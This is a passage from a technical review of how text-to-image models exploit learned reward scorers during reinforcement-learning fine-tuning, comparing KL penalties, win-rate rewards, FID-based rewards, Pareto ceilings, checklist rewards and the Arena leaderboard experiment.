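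Because of the factor $(1-t)/t$, the penalty for the same change is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$ if the steps are equally long. Late changes, which mostly affect texture and colour, are therefore penalised more heavily, and this may partly explain why the penalty helps.

Liu and colleagues report that a model trained with a well-chosen penalty can reach the same reward as one trained without it, but training takes longer. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists an aesthetic score of 5.92 for their PickScore runs with the penalty and 6.15 without it. ImageReward was slightly higher with the penalty, at 1.28 against 1.24.

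The cost is clearer when the number of training steps is fixed. In *GARDO*, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on the accuracy of lettering in its pictures, and in separate runs for 2,000 steps on GenEval. They used HPSv3 as a held-out scorer:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
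| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The penalty prevented the fall in HPSv3 and preserved nearly all of the base model's variety, but it reduced the gain in GenEval by about two fifths. It also limited improvement in abilities that the researchers wanted. In a counting test, they trained models on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model got 1% right, a model trained without a penalty got 28%, and one trained with $\beta=0.04$ got only 9%.

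A weaker penalty can lower the rewards much less. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a penalty with $\beta=0.001$ reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2 when a newer FLUX model trained on several rewards at once, and none of the rewards ended lower. But the penalty always pulls the model towards the base model's mix of outputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which does not deal with image models, points out that this helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training was already suppressing an exploit, and raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

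GARDO applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures, about 10% of each batch. A picture is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the trained reward than on the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, a picture that beats 90% of the batch on the trained reward but only 30% and 50% on the other two, an average of 40%, has a suspicion score of $0.9-0.4=0.5$. Nobody has to name the feature that raised the reward, but a feature that raises all three scores would go undetected. GARDO also periodically resets the reference model to the current one, so there is no fixed limit on how far the model can drift in total.

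### Win rates instead of scores

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace reward exploitation to this division. In an earlier example, pictures with scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.33 received advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.2998, 0.2999, 0.3000 and 0.3003 give the same advantages, because the differences and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller. Scorers are not reliable to four decimal places, but training still encourages the fourth picture as strongly as if it were clearly the best. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

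The method replaces the scores with comparisons. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better picture in each pair from the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the model ranks the four pictures in the same order as the scores did, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are safer because they are spread more widely than scores. However, their method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. In a group of four, this produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the training signal is about as large as it is with scores. When the judge's choices form a consistent ranking, win rates still limit how much one picture with an extreme score can dominate. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage falls from 2.65 with scores to 1.53 with win rates.

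Win rates can also make a trivial difference count for more. This happens in a group with one bad picture and three good ones:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2500 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.2999 | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.3000 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.3001 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.34 |

Training on scores treats the three good pictures almost alike, whereas training on win rates discourages one of them and strongly encourages another because of a difference of 0.0002. The safety of using win rates therefore depends largely on how the judge ranks nearly equal pictures. The effects cancel over many groups if it ranks them more or less at random, but accumulate if it always ranks the glossier picture higher.

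Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with eight pictures per prompt and compared the results with ordinary score-based training. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each picture contains specific things the prompt asked for. UnifiedReward is a scorer from the same series as the pairwise judge.

| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
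|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 scores led to severe oversaturation from about step 160, and training on UnifiedReward scores made the pictures unnaturally dark. The researchers also trained on UnifiedReward's scores converted into win rates, which changed how the scores were used but not the scorer. Sample pictures from this run darkened much less. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main reason for the greater stability. On UniGenBench, however, changing the judge mattered more than switching to win rates. Pref-GRPO beat ordinary UnifiedReward training by 5.84 points, of which the switch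 to win rates accounts for 0.70 and the new judge for 5.14.

PickScore and ImageReward rose even in the HPSv2 run, whose sample pictures are visibly oversaturated, so gains on these scorers are weak evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids exploitation. Pref-GRPO's sample pictures are more reassuring because they keep FLUX's original look. Wang and colleagues had people check Gemini's answers but report no human ratings of the trained models' pictures.

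The pairwise judge may well have biases of its own. The closest test to this was one in which Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of its decisions. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is not surprising, because random reversals turn an expected win rate of $w$ into

$$0.9w+0.1(1-w)=0.1+0.8w$$

This keeps the pictures in the same order on average, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread. A consistent bias, however, would change the order. If the judge always chose the darker of two similar pictures, the darkest of eight similar pictures would have a win rate of 1 in every group. The test suggested earlier for saturation could also detect this bias, using darkened copies of pictures.

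The *GARDO* results also cast some doubt on the diagnosis. Leaving out the division raised HPSv3 by about 0.2 in each task, which undid only a small part of the damage. The division may matter more for preference scorers such as HPSv2, whose scores within a group lie very close together. Comparing pictures also takes longer than scoring them. With eight pictures per prompt, computing the reward took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

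### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

A pairwise judge compares pictures made for the same prompt, so a look that wins for every prompt can still dominate the model's output. One way to prevent this is to compare the output as a whole with real pictures. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes a method called DDRL that does this through its penalty, which measures how improbable the model has made real pictures rather than how far the model's own pictures stray from the base model. The penalty can therefore increase when the model stops producing a certain kind of picture.

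Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, make the comparison with real pictures the reward itself. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones as a set. An image recognition network turns every picture into a list of features. FID then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set and measures the distance between the two curves. For a single feature, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, this is

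$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_{gen}-\mu_{real})^2+(\sigma_{gen}-\sigma_{real})^2$$

Suppose that the feature is brightness, that real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the generator's pictures have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The model then begins to replace some of its pictures with very bright ones, all with a brightness of 2:

| Share of very bright pictures | FID (lower is better) |
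|---|---|
| 0% | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0.041 |
| 20% | 0.165 |

A scorer that favours brightness would reward each of these pictures. FID rewards the first few, because the generator made too few bright pictures, but beyond about 5% each additional one makes the set less like the real photographs.

Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 pictures, which is far too slow to do at every training step, and a single score for the whole set doesn't show which pictures helped. Li and colleagues therefore keep a reference set of 5,000 generated pictures. They swap 50 of them for new pictures of the same classes, recompute FID, and use the negative of the new FID as the reward for all 50. Repeating this with other batches of 50 shows which batches improve the set. The current model generates a new reference set every ten steps.

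They tested this on SiT, a diffusion model that makes pictures of the 1,000 kinds of object in the ImageNet photo collection. FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 training steps, and a similar distance based on a different network's features fell from 230 to 165, so the gain was not specific to the network used for the reward. Results on variety were mixed. Recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, a related measure, rose from 0.870 to 0.895.

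The improvement also depended on the sampler. The one used in training adds fresh noise at each step, but SiT improved very little with the faster sampler that developers usually prefer, which doesn't add noise at each step. Li and colleagues avoided this problem for a second ImageNet model, EDM2, by leaving its networks untouched and using the reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of the model. The gains were small, from 3.74 to 3.52 for one model size and from 2.57 to 2.52 for another.

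None of the successful runs used a human preference reward. Li and colleagues used one only as a contrast, training SiT on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising. FID rose to 34.26, the images lost their variety, and strange rainbow patterns appeared. The only written prompts in the experiments were class names. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on text-to-image generation, where there are no classes from which to build a balanced reference set.

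The method avoids exploitation of a preference score by not using one. Its target is resemblance to a collection of photographs, including any look that is common in the collection. This suits a developer who wants realism and has a good collection. A developer who wants pictures more beautiful than those in the collection would still need some measure of beauty, and whether FID could limit exploitation of that measure is untested.

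### Giving each prompt its own ceiling

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes exploitation partly to differences in how high a score each prompt allows. An image of a plain grey pebble may never score as highly as one of a castle at sunset. If training pushes both towards the same high target, the pebble image can reach it only through a feature the scorer overrates.

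In their formula, ordinary training minimises a fixed target $C$ minus the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

They argue that exploitation occurs when $C$ is higher than a prompt's outputs can score without exploiting the reward. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because $C$ is a constant and disappears from the gradient, so lowering it for the pebble would change nothing. However, the loss always rewards a higher score and has no point at which training should stop, which is a related flaw.

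In this remedy, the base model makes 50 pictures for each prompt before training, and several scorers rate them all. The program keeps every picture that no other picture matches or beats on all scores at once. These pictures form the Pareto frontier for that prompt. During training, an algorithm matches the scores of new, worse pictures to points on the frontier so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. This kind of matching is called optimal transport.

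For example, suppose two pictures on the frontier score (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), where the first number measures prompt faithfulness and the second preference. Training produces two new pictures that score (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5). Matching them to the frontier in that order gives a total squared distance of $0.18+0.18=0.36$, while the opposite matching gives $0.36+0.36=0.72$, so the algorithm chooses the first. (The real algorithm blurs the matching slightly.) Each new picture then has to gain 0.3 on both scores. Once both pictures do, the distance is zero and training stops pushing their scores up, whereas a weighted sum would continue to reward higher scores.

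The frontier consists of the base model's own best pictures, so training teaches the model to do regularly what it already does occasionally. This limits how far training can exaggerate a proxy feature, but it doesn't remove the proxy. If a scorer overrates gloss, some of the glossiest of the 50 pictures will be on the frontier.

Ba and colleagues started with four scorers. They call CLIP and HPS weak, and they call ICT and HP, which they had introduced the year before, strong. They base this distinction on accuracies of about 88% for ICT and HP and 73% for HPS. On people's votes alone, however, ICT and HP combined had done worse than PickScore.

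Every 100 steps, GPT-4o examines sample pictures and removes a scorer if it sees signs of exploitation. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and each time training went back 100 steps. From step 800, training continued with only ICT and HP, and a moving frontier made from the model's current best pictures replaced the fixed one. This last stage has no fixed ceiling, so only the quality of the two remaining scorers protects against exploitation.

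GPT-4o also has a list of each scorer's known faults, such as oversaturation and vertical stripes for HPS, and pixelated texture for CLIP. This part of the method does name the exploited features, and it seems important. With fixed frontiers alone, 7.4% of pictures beat the base model's on all four scores. Adding GPT-4o raised this to 14.9%, and adding the moving frontier raised it to 17.1%.

Ten human annotators compared pairs of pictures for 300 prompts, considering both faithfulness and visual appeal. They preferred the new method's pictures to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76.3% of comparisons. They also preferred them to pictures from models trained on a weighted sum of all four scores (79.6%), on HPS alone (74.2%) and on HP alone (61.3%). All of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each may rest on only 93 judgements. If so, the lead over the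 model trained on HP alone is only about two standard errors.

HP alone came closest, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from using HP and dropping the two weak scorers. Ba and colleagues didn't include a weighted sum of just ICT and HP, which would have been the most useful comparison. They did test a model trained towards a separate ceiling for each score, without optimal transport. Annotators preferred the full method in 68.8% of comparisons with this model, but the model also kept all four scorers throughout.

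### The same reward with different trainers

The training algorithm can also affect how much damage a flawed reward does. GRPO normally limits each update by clipping, so a denoising step behind a high-scoring picture stops contributing once its probability has risen by a set margin. According to *GRPO-Guard*, a bias in the ratio of new to old probabilities prevents this limit from ever taking effect in Flow-GRPO, so training keeps raising the probability of high-scoring pictures unchecked.

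GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio and was trained on lettering accuracy. With or without a KL penalty of 0.04, it learned faster and achieved better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO with that penalty. Evaluators who compared 100 pairs of pictures also clearly preferred its image quality to that of the uncorrected method. Both methods used the same reward, so the difference came from the size and balance of the updates.

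*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that makes a picture in a few steps. One of the rewards again measured only the accuracy of lettering, so a model could earn the full reward with a legible sign in front of a blurred street.

Lin and colleagues found that held-out scores often fell further with trainers that train a second network to imitate the generator's current output. A trainer may do more damage simply because it raises the reward further, so a fair comparison needs checkpoints saved when each model first reached the same reward.

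## Training on millions of human votes: the Arena experiment

Most of the scorers described so far learned from fewer than a million human choices, many of them between pictures that now look dated. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard of image generators, has enough data to test whether these scorers fail because they learned from too few votes. On its website, people enter a prompt, see pictures from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena (2026) lists 5.37 million votes on its text-to-image leaderboard of 3 June.

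In October 2026, researchers at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, reported such a test in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a scorer on about 5 million votes and used it to train two strong open generators. Optimising the score alone failed in a familiar way. Combining the score with other rewards worked much better, and Arena's voters liked the resulting models.

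### A scorer built from five million votes

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 models. The researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts, then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B with the Bradley-Terry loss described at the start. Qwen3.6-27B is a vision-language model far larger than the CLIP networks behind PickScore and HPSv2.

Scorers of this kind predict votes well. Arena reports that an image scorer trained on over 3 million of its votes beat comparable scorers by more than 9 points on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a test of agreement with human choices.

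To make the new scorer rely less on colour and lighting, the researchers randomly altered every training picture, changing brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% in either direction, shifting the hue slightly and adding faint noise. The votes stay the same, so a small difference in saturation is no longer a reliable clue to the winner. But the alterations don't remove large differences. If one picture starts 30% more saturated than the other, it will still be at least about 18% more saturated afterwards, since $1.3\times0.95/1.05\approx1.18$.

 

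The scorer can therefore still learn to favour saturation if voters tend to choose the more saturated picture. The researchers report no comparison with a scorer trained on unaltered pictures.

### Optimising the score alone

The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter successor to FLUX.1-dev, with a method called DiffusionNFT. In each round, the generator makes 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, and every picture's reward $R$ becomes a weight between −1 and 1:

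$$w=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{R-\text{mean of the prompt's 24 rewards}}{5\times\text{standard deviation over the batch}},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

With the researchers' settings, the loss for a single picture is smallest when the network's new prediction is

$$v_\theta=v_{old}+w\,(v_{target}-v_{old})$$

Here $v_{old}$ is the prediction before the update, and $v_{target}$ is the prediction that would recover this picture from its noisy version. A weight of 0.2 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards $v_{target}$, and a weight of −0.2 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. In practice, 1,152 pictures influence the prediction at once, and each update is small.

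The standard deviation comes from the whole batch, so when a prompt's 24 pictures score almost the same, their weights stay close to zero. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues blamed exploitation on dividing by each group's own standard deviation. The Arena experiment does not do this, yet the score still failed.

Gemini-3.5-flash compared the trained model's pictures with the base model's for 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair in both orders, using a rubric from Hu and colleagues that covers faithfulness, lettering and overall quality. The reward kept rising during training, but the win rate soon levelled off and then fell. The best of five saved versions won 50.7% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.0% to 53.3%. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best version using the same prompts.

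Ideogram-4, the highest-ranked open model on the leaderboard, did much worse. Its best version won only 26.6% of comparisons with the base model, even with an extra reward for correct lettering. The researchers added this reward to all their Ideogram-4 runs because training could damage the model's text.

On FLUX.2, PickScore alone had a win rate of 46.1% with Gemini as the judge, which rated the Arena scorer, trained on the larger set of votes, higher. A second judge, GPT-5.4, reversed the order, with 41.7% for the Arena scorer and 51.7% for PickScore. Neither judge found a clear improvement over the base model with either scorer.

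Gemini's separate verdicts on faithfulness and aesthetics suggest why. The model trained on the Arena score fell below 50% on faithfulness and kept falling, but it stayed at or above 50% on aesthetics. A single score can rise when a picture becomes prettier but loses a requested object, and prettiness was apparently easier to increase than faithfulness.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same trade-off with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training on HPSv3 raised the model's HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its faithfulness by about 14%. A model trained on a combination of four public scorers won only 38.2% of comparisons with its base model.

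### Checklists for what the prompt asks

The Arena researchers added a reward for faithfulness, using a checklist method from Ban and colleagues. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers them for every picture, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

One user asked for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The prompt has 16 questions, and some depend on others. If the picture has no skulls, the answers to whether they are tiny and whether they belong to the mandala also count as "no". A picture that lacks only the skulls scores 13/16, or 0.81. One without a mandala scores 8/16, or 0.5, because seven other questions depend on the mandala.

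Without this rule, a judge might answer yes to a question about a missing object's colour or size because something else in the picture fits. When Ban and colleagues ignored the dependencies, their model won only 45.8% of comparisons against a model trained with them. An earlier version of the judge was right on 91.9% of 1,810 questions when they checked it against a human annotator.

The checklist is a poor reward by itself. FLUX.2 trained only on faithfulness won 36.6% of comparisons with the base model, and its pictures lost detail and requested styles. Adding the Arena score raised the win rate to 58.9%. The researchers standardised both rewards over the batch before adding them, so that neither dominated because of its scale.

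A model can also exploit the faithfulness reward by adding obvious objects so that the judge finds them. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on both rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The lettering in the animal-counting experiment was a similar addition.

A constraint checklist discourages such additions. For a logo with no background, it covers whether the background is plain, the picture still looks like a logo, and there are no prominent objects that the user did not request. But many users want the model to invent details, so Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict ones, 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts. For example, a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open.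 Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and in 89.5% of cases they agreed with Gemini on whether the prompt was strict.

Without this gate, training on the constraint reward removed harmless background details, and in one example left a flat white field, because plainness had become a proxy for following instructions. Adding the gate raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena scorer and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. Judged by GPT-5.4, the gain was large with PickScore but less than a point with the Arena scorer.

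### How much the extra votes help

These are the win rates against FLUX.2-dev, in per cent, for the two scorers and the two judges:

| Rewards | Arena scorer, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| With faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With faithfulness and gated constraints | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |

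According to both judges, the checklists helped with both scorers. The benefit of the larger scorer is less certain. With all three rewards, the Arena version led by 6.1 points according to Gemini, but the PickScore version led by 5.0 according to GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single training run.

The researchers also varied the number of votes behind the Arena scorer. They saved it at several points during its one pass through the data, then used each version in the full combination with both checklists:

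| Votes used to train the scorer | Win rate, % |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7 |
| About 100,000 | 60.7 |
| About 500,000 | 61.1 |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2 |

Most of the gain came within the first 100,000 votes. Increasing the number of votes another 56-fold added 3.5 points, or about two points per tenfold increase. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the middle two results are indistinguishable.

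The smallest version also received only about ten updates, because it was trained on 10,000 votes at about 1,000 per update. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than more varied data. Every run also used the checklists, so these results don't measure whether more votes reduce exploitation when the score is used alone.

### Garbled text and unwanted photorealism

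The researchers then examined 205 failures of the best model trained with both checklists and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and it made photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for another style. For example, a prompt for a scene in the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow produced an image that looked like a film still. The researchers don't say how many failures belonged to each type.

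The checklists could penalise an image for losing the requested style, but the image may fail only one or two of the 18 questions, and a higher preference score can outweigh that. Photorealism might raise the preference score if the scorer applies what wins votes on photorealistic prompts to prompts that ask for something else. About 43% of the more than 4 million prompts Arena analysed belonged to its category for photorealistic and cinematic pictures.

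The garbled text may have come from the base model. According to FLUX.2's official instructions for rewriting prompts, the model produces gibberish on signs and screens unless the prompt gives the wording. If pictures with lettering also look richer or more professional, training could increase both the lettering and that look. The researchers tested neither explanation.

They built a detector for each exploit. One asks whether the picture contains garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other asks whether it looks more photographic than the base model's picture, and applies only when the prompt requests a non-photographic style. Hong and colleagues had added ArtifactReward as a separate reward for clean pictures, but here a detector can only cancel a reward. If $z$ is the standardised preference score, and $v$ is 1 when an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score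 is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

A positive score becomes zero, while a negative one stays as it was. A picture never gains anything by passing.

The table shows how this differs from an ordinary reward, using an invented group of four pictures. It gives each picture's advantage over the group mean, leaving out the checklists and the final scaling. For the ordinary reward, it assumes that 10% of the batch fails the detector, so standardising gives a pass 0.33 points and a failure −3.

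| Picture | Preference score | Advantage with veto | Advantage with added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, garbled text | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.07 |
| Attractive, clean | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.47 |
| Dull, clean | −0.4 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Dull, garbled text | −2.0 | −1.6 | −3.67 |

Without a detector, training would favour the attractive picture with garbled text. The veto ranks the clean attractive picture first and does not encourage the dull clean one. The added reward also strongly encourages the dull one, only because it has no garbled text. A generator could then earn the reward by making plain pictures without lettering.

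The added reward also penalises each failure more heavily as the exploit gets rarer. If only 1% of pictures fail, the gap between passing and failing grows from 3.3 to about 10 standard deviations, enough to outweigh the other rewards.

This probably explains much of the difference in the results. With the Arena scorer, the model trained on the added reward won 52.6% of comparisons with the base model, while the one trained with the veto won 63.5%. With PickScore, the win rates were 41.9% and 57.1%. GPT-5.4's judgements gave the same order in both cases. With the Arena scorer, omitting the check on which prompts a detector should apply to lowered the win rate to 55.9%.

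The veto did not improve the overall result. The model won 63.5% with it and 64.2% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. But the researchers don't report how often either exploit occurred before and after, so how much the veto reduced them is unknown. The example also shows a limit of the veto. The attractive picture with garbled text loses its bonus but still has an advantage of 0.4, so it is not treated as worse than the group average.

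### Averaging two models

The models with and without the veto failed on different prompts. The one without it clearly lost to the base model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the one with it on 234, but only 92 of these were the same. The researchers therefore averaged the changes that training had made to the two models' weights:

$$\Delta W=\tfrac12\Delta W_1+\tfrac12\Delta W_2$$

The averaged model won 66.0% of comparisons with the base model. Its win rate was 56.0% on the prompts that only the model without the veto had lost, and 39.7% on those that only the model with the veto had lost. With PickScore, averaging gave a win rate of 62.6%, also higher than that of either original model.

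Part of the gain may come from averaging making the weight changes smaller. If the two changes are equally large and at right angles, their average is 71% as large as either one. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down a trained model's weight changes gave the best trade-off between two scorers. Averaging two saved versions from the same run, which are probably more alike, gave 64.4%. Testing one of the models with its changes scaled down would help separate the two explanations.

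### The live vote

The researchers also entered their models on Arena's leaderboard, where people compared them blind with other generators. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8. The version trained with both checklists scored 1190.3, and the averaged model 1202.1. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5 with the checklists and the lettering reward.

On this scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

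$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The averaged model scored 69 points higher than FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. This falls between GPT-5.4's estimate of 57.2% and Gemini's 66.0%. The margins of error are 13 and 14 points, so the gain over the base model is clear, but the further 12 points from averaging could be noise. The top model on the June leaderboard had 1384 points and would beat the averaged model about three times in four.

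Arena also uses scorers trained on its votes to give new models provisional scores, so it matters that people cast the votes described here. For models released after one scorer's training data ended, the provisional ranking correlated with the live one at more than 0.98. That is impressive for ordinary models, but if a generator were trained on the same scorer, its provisional score would largely repeat its training reward.

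The researchers did not enter the model trained on the preference score alone in the Arena, so the evidence for its failure comes from AI judges, which are imperfect. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, a related model, was 75–80% accurate on their benchmark, compared with over 90% for people.

Ban and colleagues got somewhat reassuring results when they collected 1,899 human votes on versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. People preferred the model trained on both PickScore and the faithfulness checklist to one trained on PickScore alone in 56.2% of comparisons, and to the base model in 55.9%. These similar figures suggest that people saw little improvement from training on PickScore alone. The model trained on both also beat one trained on HPSv3 in 63.0% of comparisons.

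### What sways the voters

A score learned from votes reflects the intended property, anything else that sways voters, and the scorer's errors in predicting votes. Live voting can expose those errors, because a generator that exploits them gains reward without gaining votes. The 69-point rise is therefore good evidence that training did more than exploit mistakes in the scorer. But if voters favour a feature that has little to do with the intended property, exploiting it raises both the reward and the leaderboard score. Training the scorer on more votes can reduce its errors, but it also makes the scorer reproduce voters' biases more accurately.

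This is no problem for a developer who only wants pictures that Arena's voters will choose, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls arena rankings the de facto "gold standard" for comparing models overall. But developers who want faithful or technically sound pictures need to know how closely votes reflect those properties.

Ban and colleagues tested the faithfulness of 11 leading generators on 310 long, difficult prompts from Arena users and compared the results with the public leaderboard. Recraft V4 came fourth for faithfulness but 29th on the leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth for faithfulness and 15th on the leaderboard. They call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness, which is a little strong, since the rank correlation across the 11 systems is about 0.64. But voters clearly respond to other things too.

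In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of pictures on several qualities. Overall preference correlated strongly with aesthetics and every other quality except the presence of the requested objects. One possible reason is that both pictures often contained the objects, in which case this quality would not distinguish them. The raters' ranking of models correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from ImgSys, another public voting site, so their tastes were probably not unusual.

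Attractive faces could also change leaderboard scores. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from the rankings of their 47 participants, who were not Arena voters. AI-generated faces led by about 124 points when matched with less attractive real photographs. The photographs led by 12 points when the real faces were more attractive, though the difference in attractiveness was also smaller. The researchers selected faces to create these differences, so an ordinary generator would gain less from making people more attractive.

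The clearest example from real votes comes from three-dimensional models. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) analysed 123,243 votes on objects generated from pictures. One generator, TRELLIS, appeared in two formats. The mesh version describes an object as a surface of polygons, and the splat version as a cloud of coloured blobs. The site displayed splats without simulated lighting, which made them look brighter. The splat version scored 78 points higher, although both came from the same underlying model. Meshes are easier to animate and edit, but voters seem to have responded more to the vivid display. Converting the output to a mesh may also have reduced its visible quality, so brightness may not explain the whole difference.

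Asking voters about image quality rather than taste can weaken a bias, as Mannering and colleagues found for attractive faces. They also corrected scores afterwards with a simple fitted adjustment based on each face's predicted attractiveness. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected score.

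Arena's own leaderboard for text offers another approach. LMSYS (2024), the group that started it, added answer length and formatting to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. For a single such feature $s$, the probability that A beats B becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma(s_A-s_B))}}$$

The votes determine $\gamma$, which measures how much the feature influences voters. The scores $r$ then compare models as if they had the same amount of the feature. For pictures, $s$ could be saturation, photorealism or the predicted attractiveness of faces. Applying this method to the votes on FLUX.2-dev and its trained versions would estimate how much of the 69-point gain remains when the pictures match on those features.

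## Emotional images: familiar subjects standing in for feeling

Preference votes are a poor test of pictures meant to disgust or sadden people. Some developers want such pictures for advertising, art or psychological treatment, and have built generators that take an emotion as well as a prompt. Most use a list of eight emotions from the psychologist Joseph Mikels and colleagues: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Success is usually measured by emotion accuracy (Emo-A), the share of pictures that an emotion classifier assigns to the requested emotion. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

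The intended property may be the emotion an image shows or the one it evokes, and these can differ. A snarling dog looks angry, but people who see it are more likely to feel fear. *EmoGenie* (2026), a benchmark, therefore has annotators label either the emotion that a depicted person shows or the one that they themselves feel when they see the picture. Most generators of emotional images are meant to evoke an emotion, though their developers don't always distinguish this from showing one.

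### From bright colours to typical subjects

Early systems changed the colours or style of an existing picture to evoke an emotion. *EmoGen* (Yang, Feng and Huang, 2024) cites one that reached an emotion accuracy of only 29%, and argues that a picture's feeling depends mostly on its subject. The EmoGen system chooses the subject itself, so a user who asks only for awe gets a picture of a lake, a valley or a snow-covered mountain.

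EmoGen is trained in two stages on EmoSet, a collection of 118,102 pictures with emotion labels. First, an image network learns to assign similar vectors to pictures with the same emotion. A second network then translates these vectors into text features that Stable Diffusion can use like a prompt.

When trained with only the ordinary denoising loss, the second network mainly learned the colours and textures that pictures of one emotion share. Amusement, for example, produced a colourful image with no clear subject. Yang and colleagues corrected this by adding an attribute loss, which uses the object or scene labels that many EmoSet pictures have. The loss is low when the translated vector is closer to the CLIP vector for the picture's own label, such as "cemetery", than to those for other labels.

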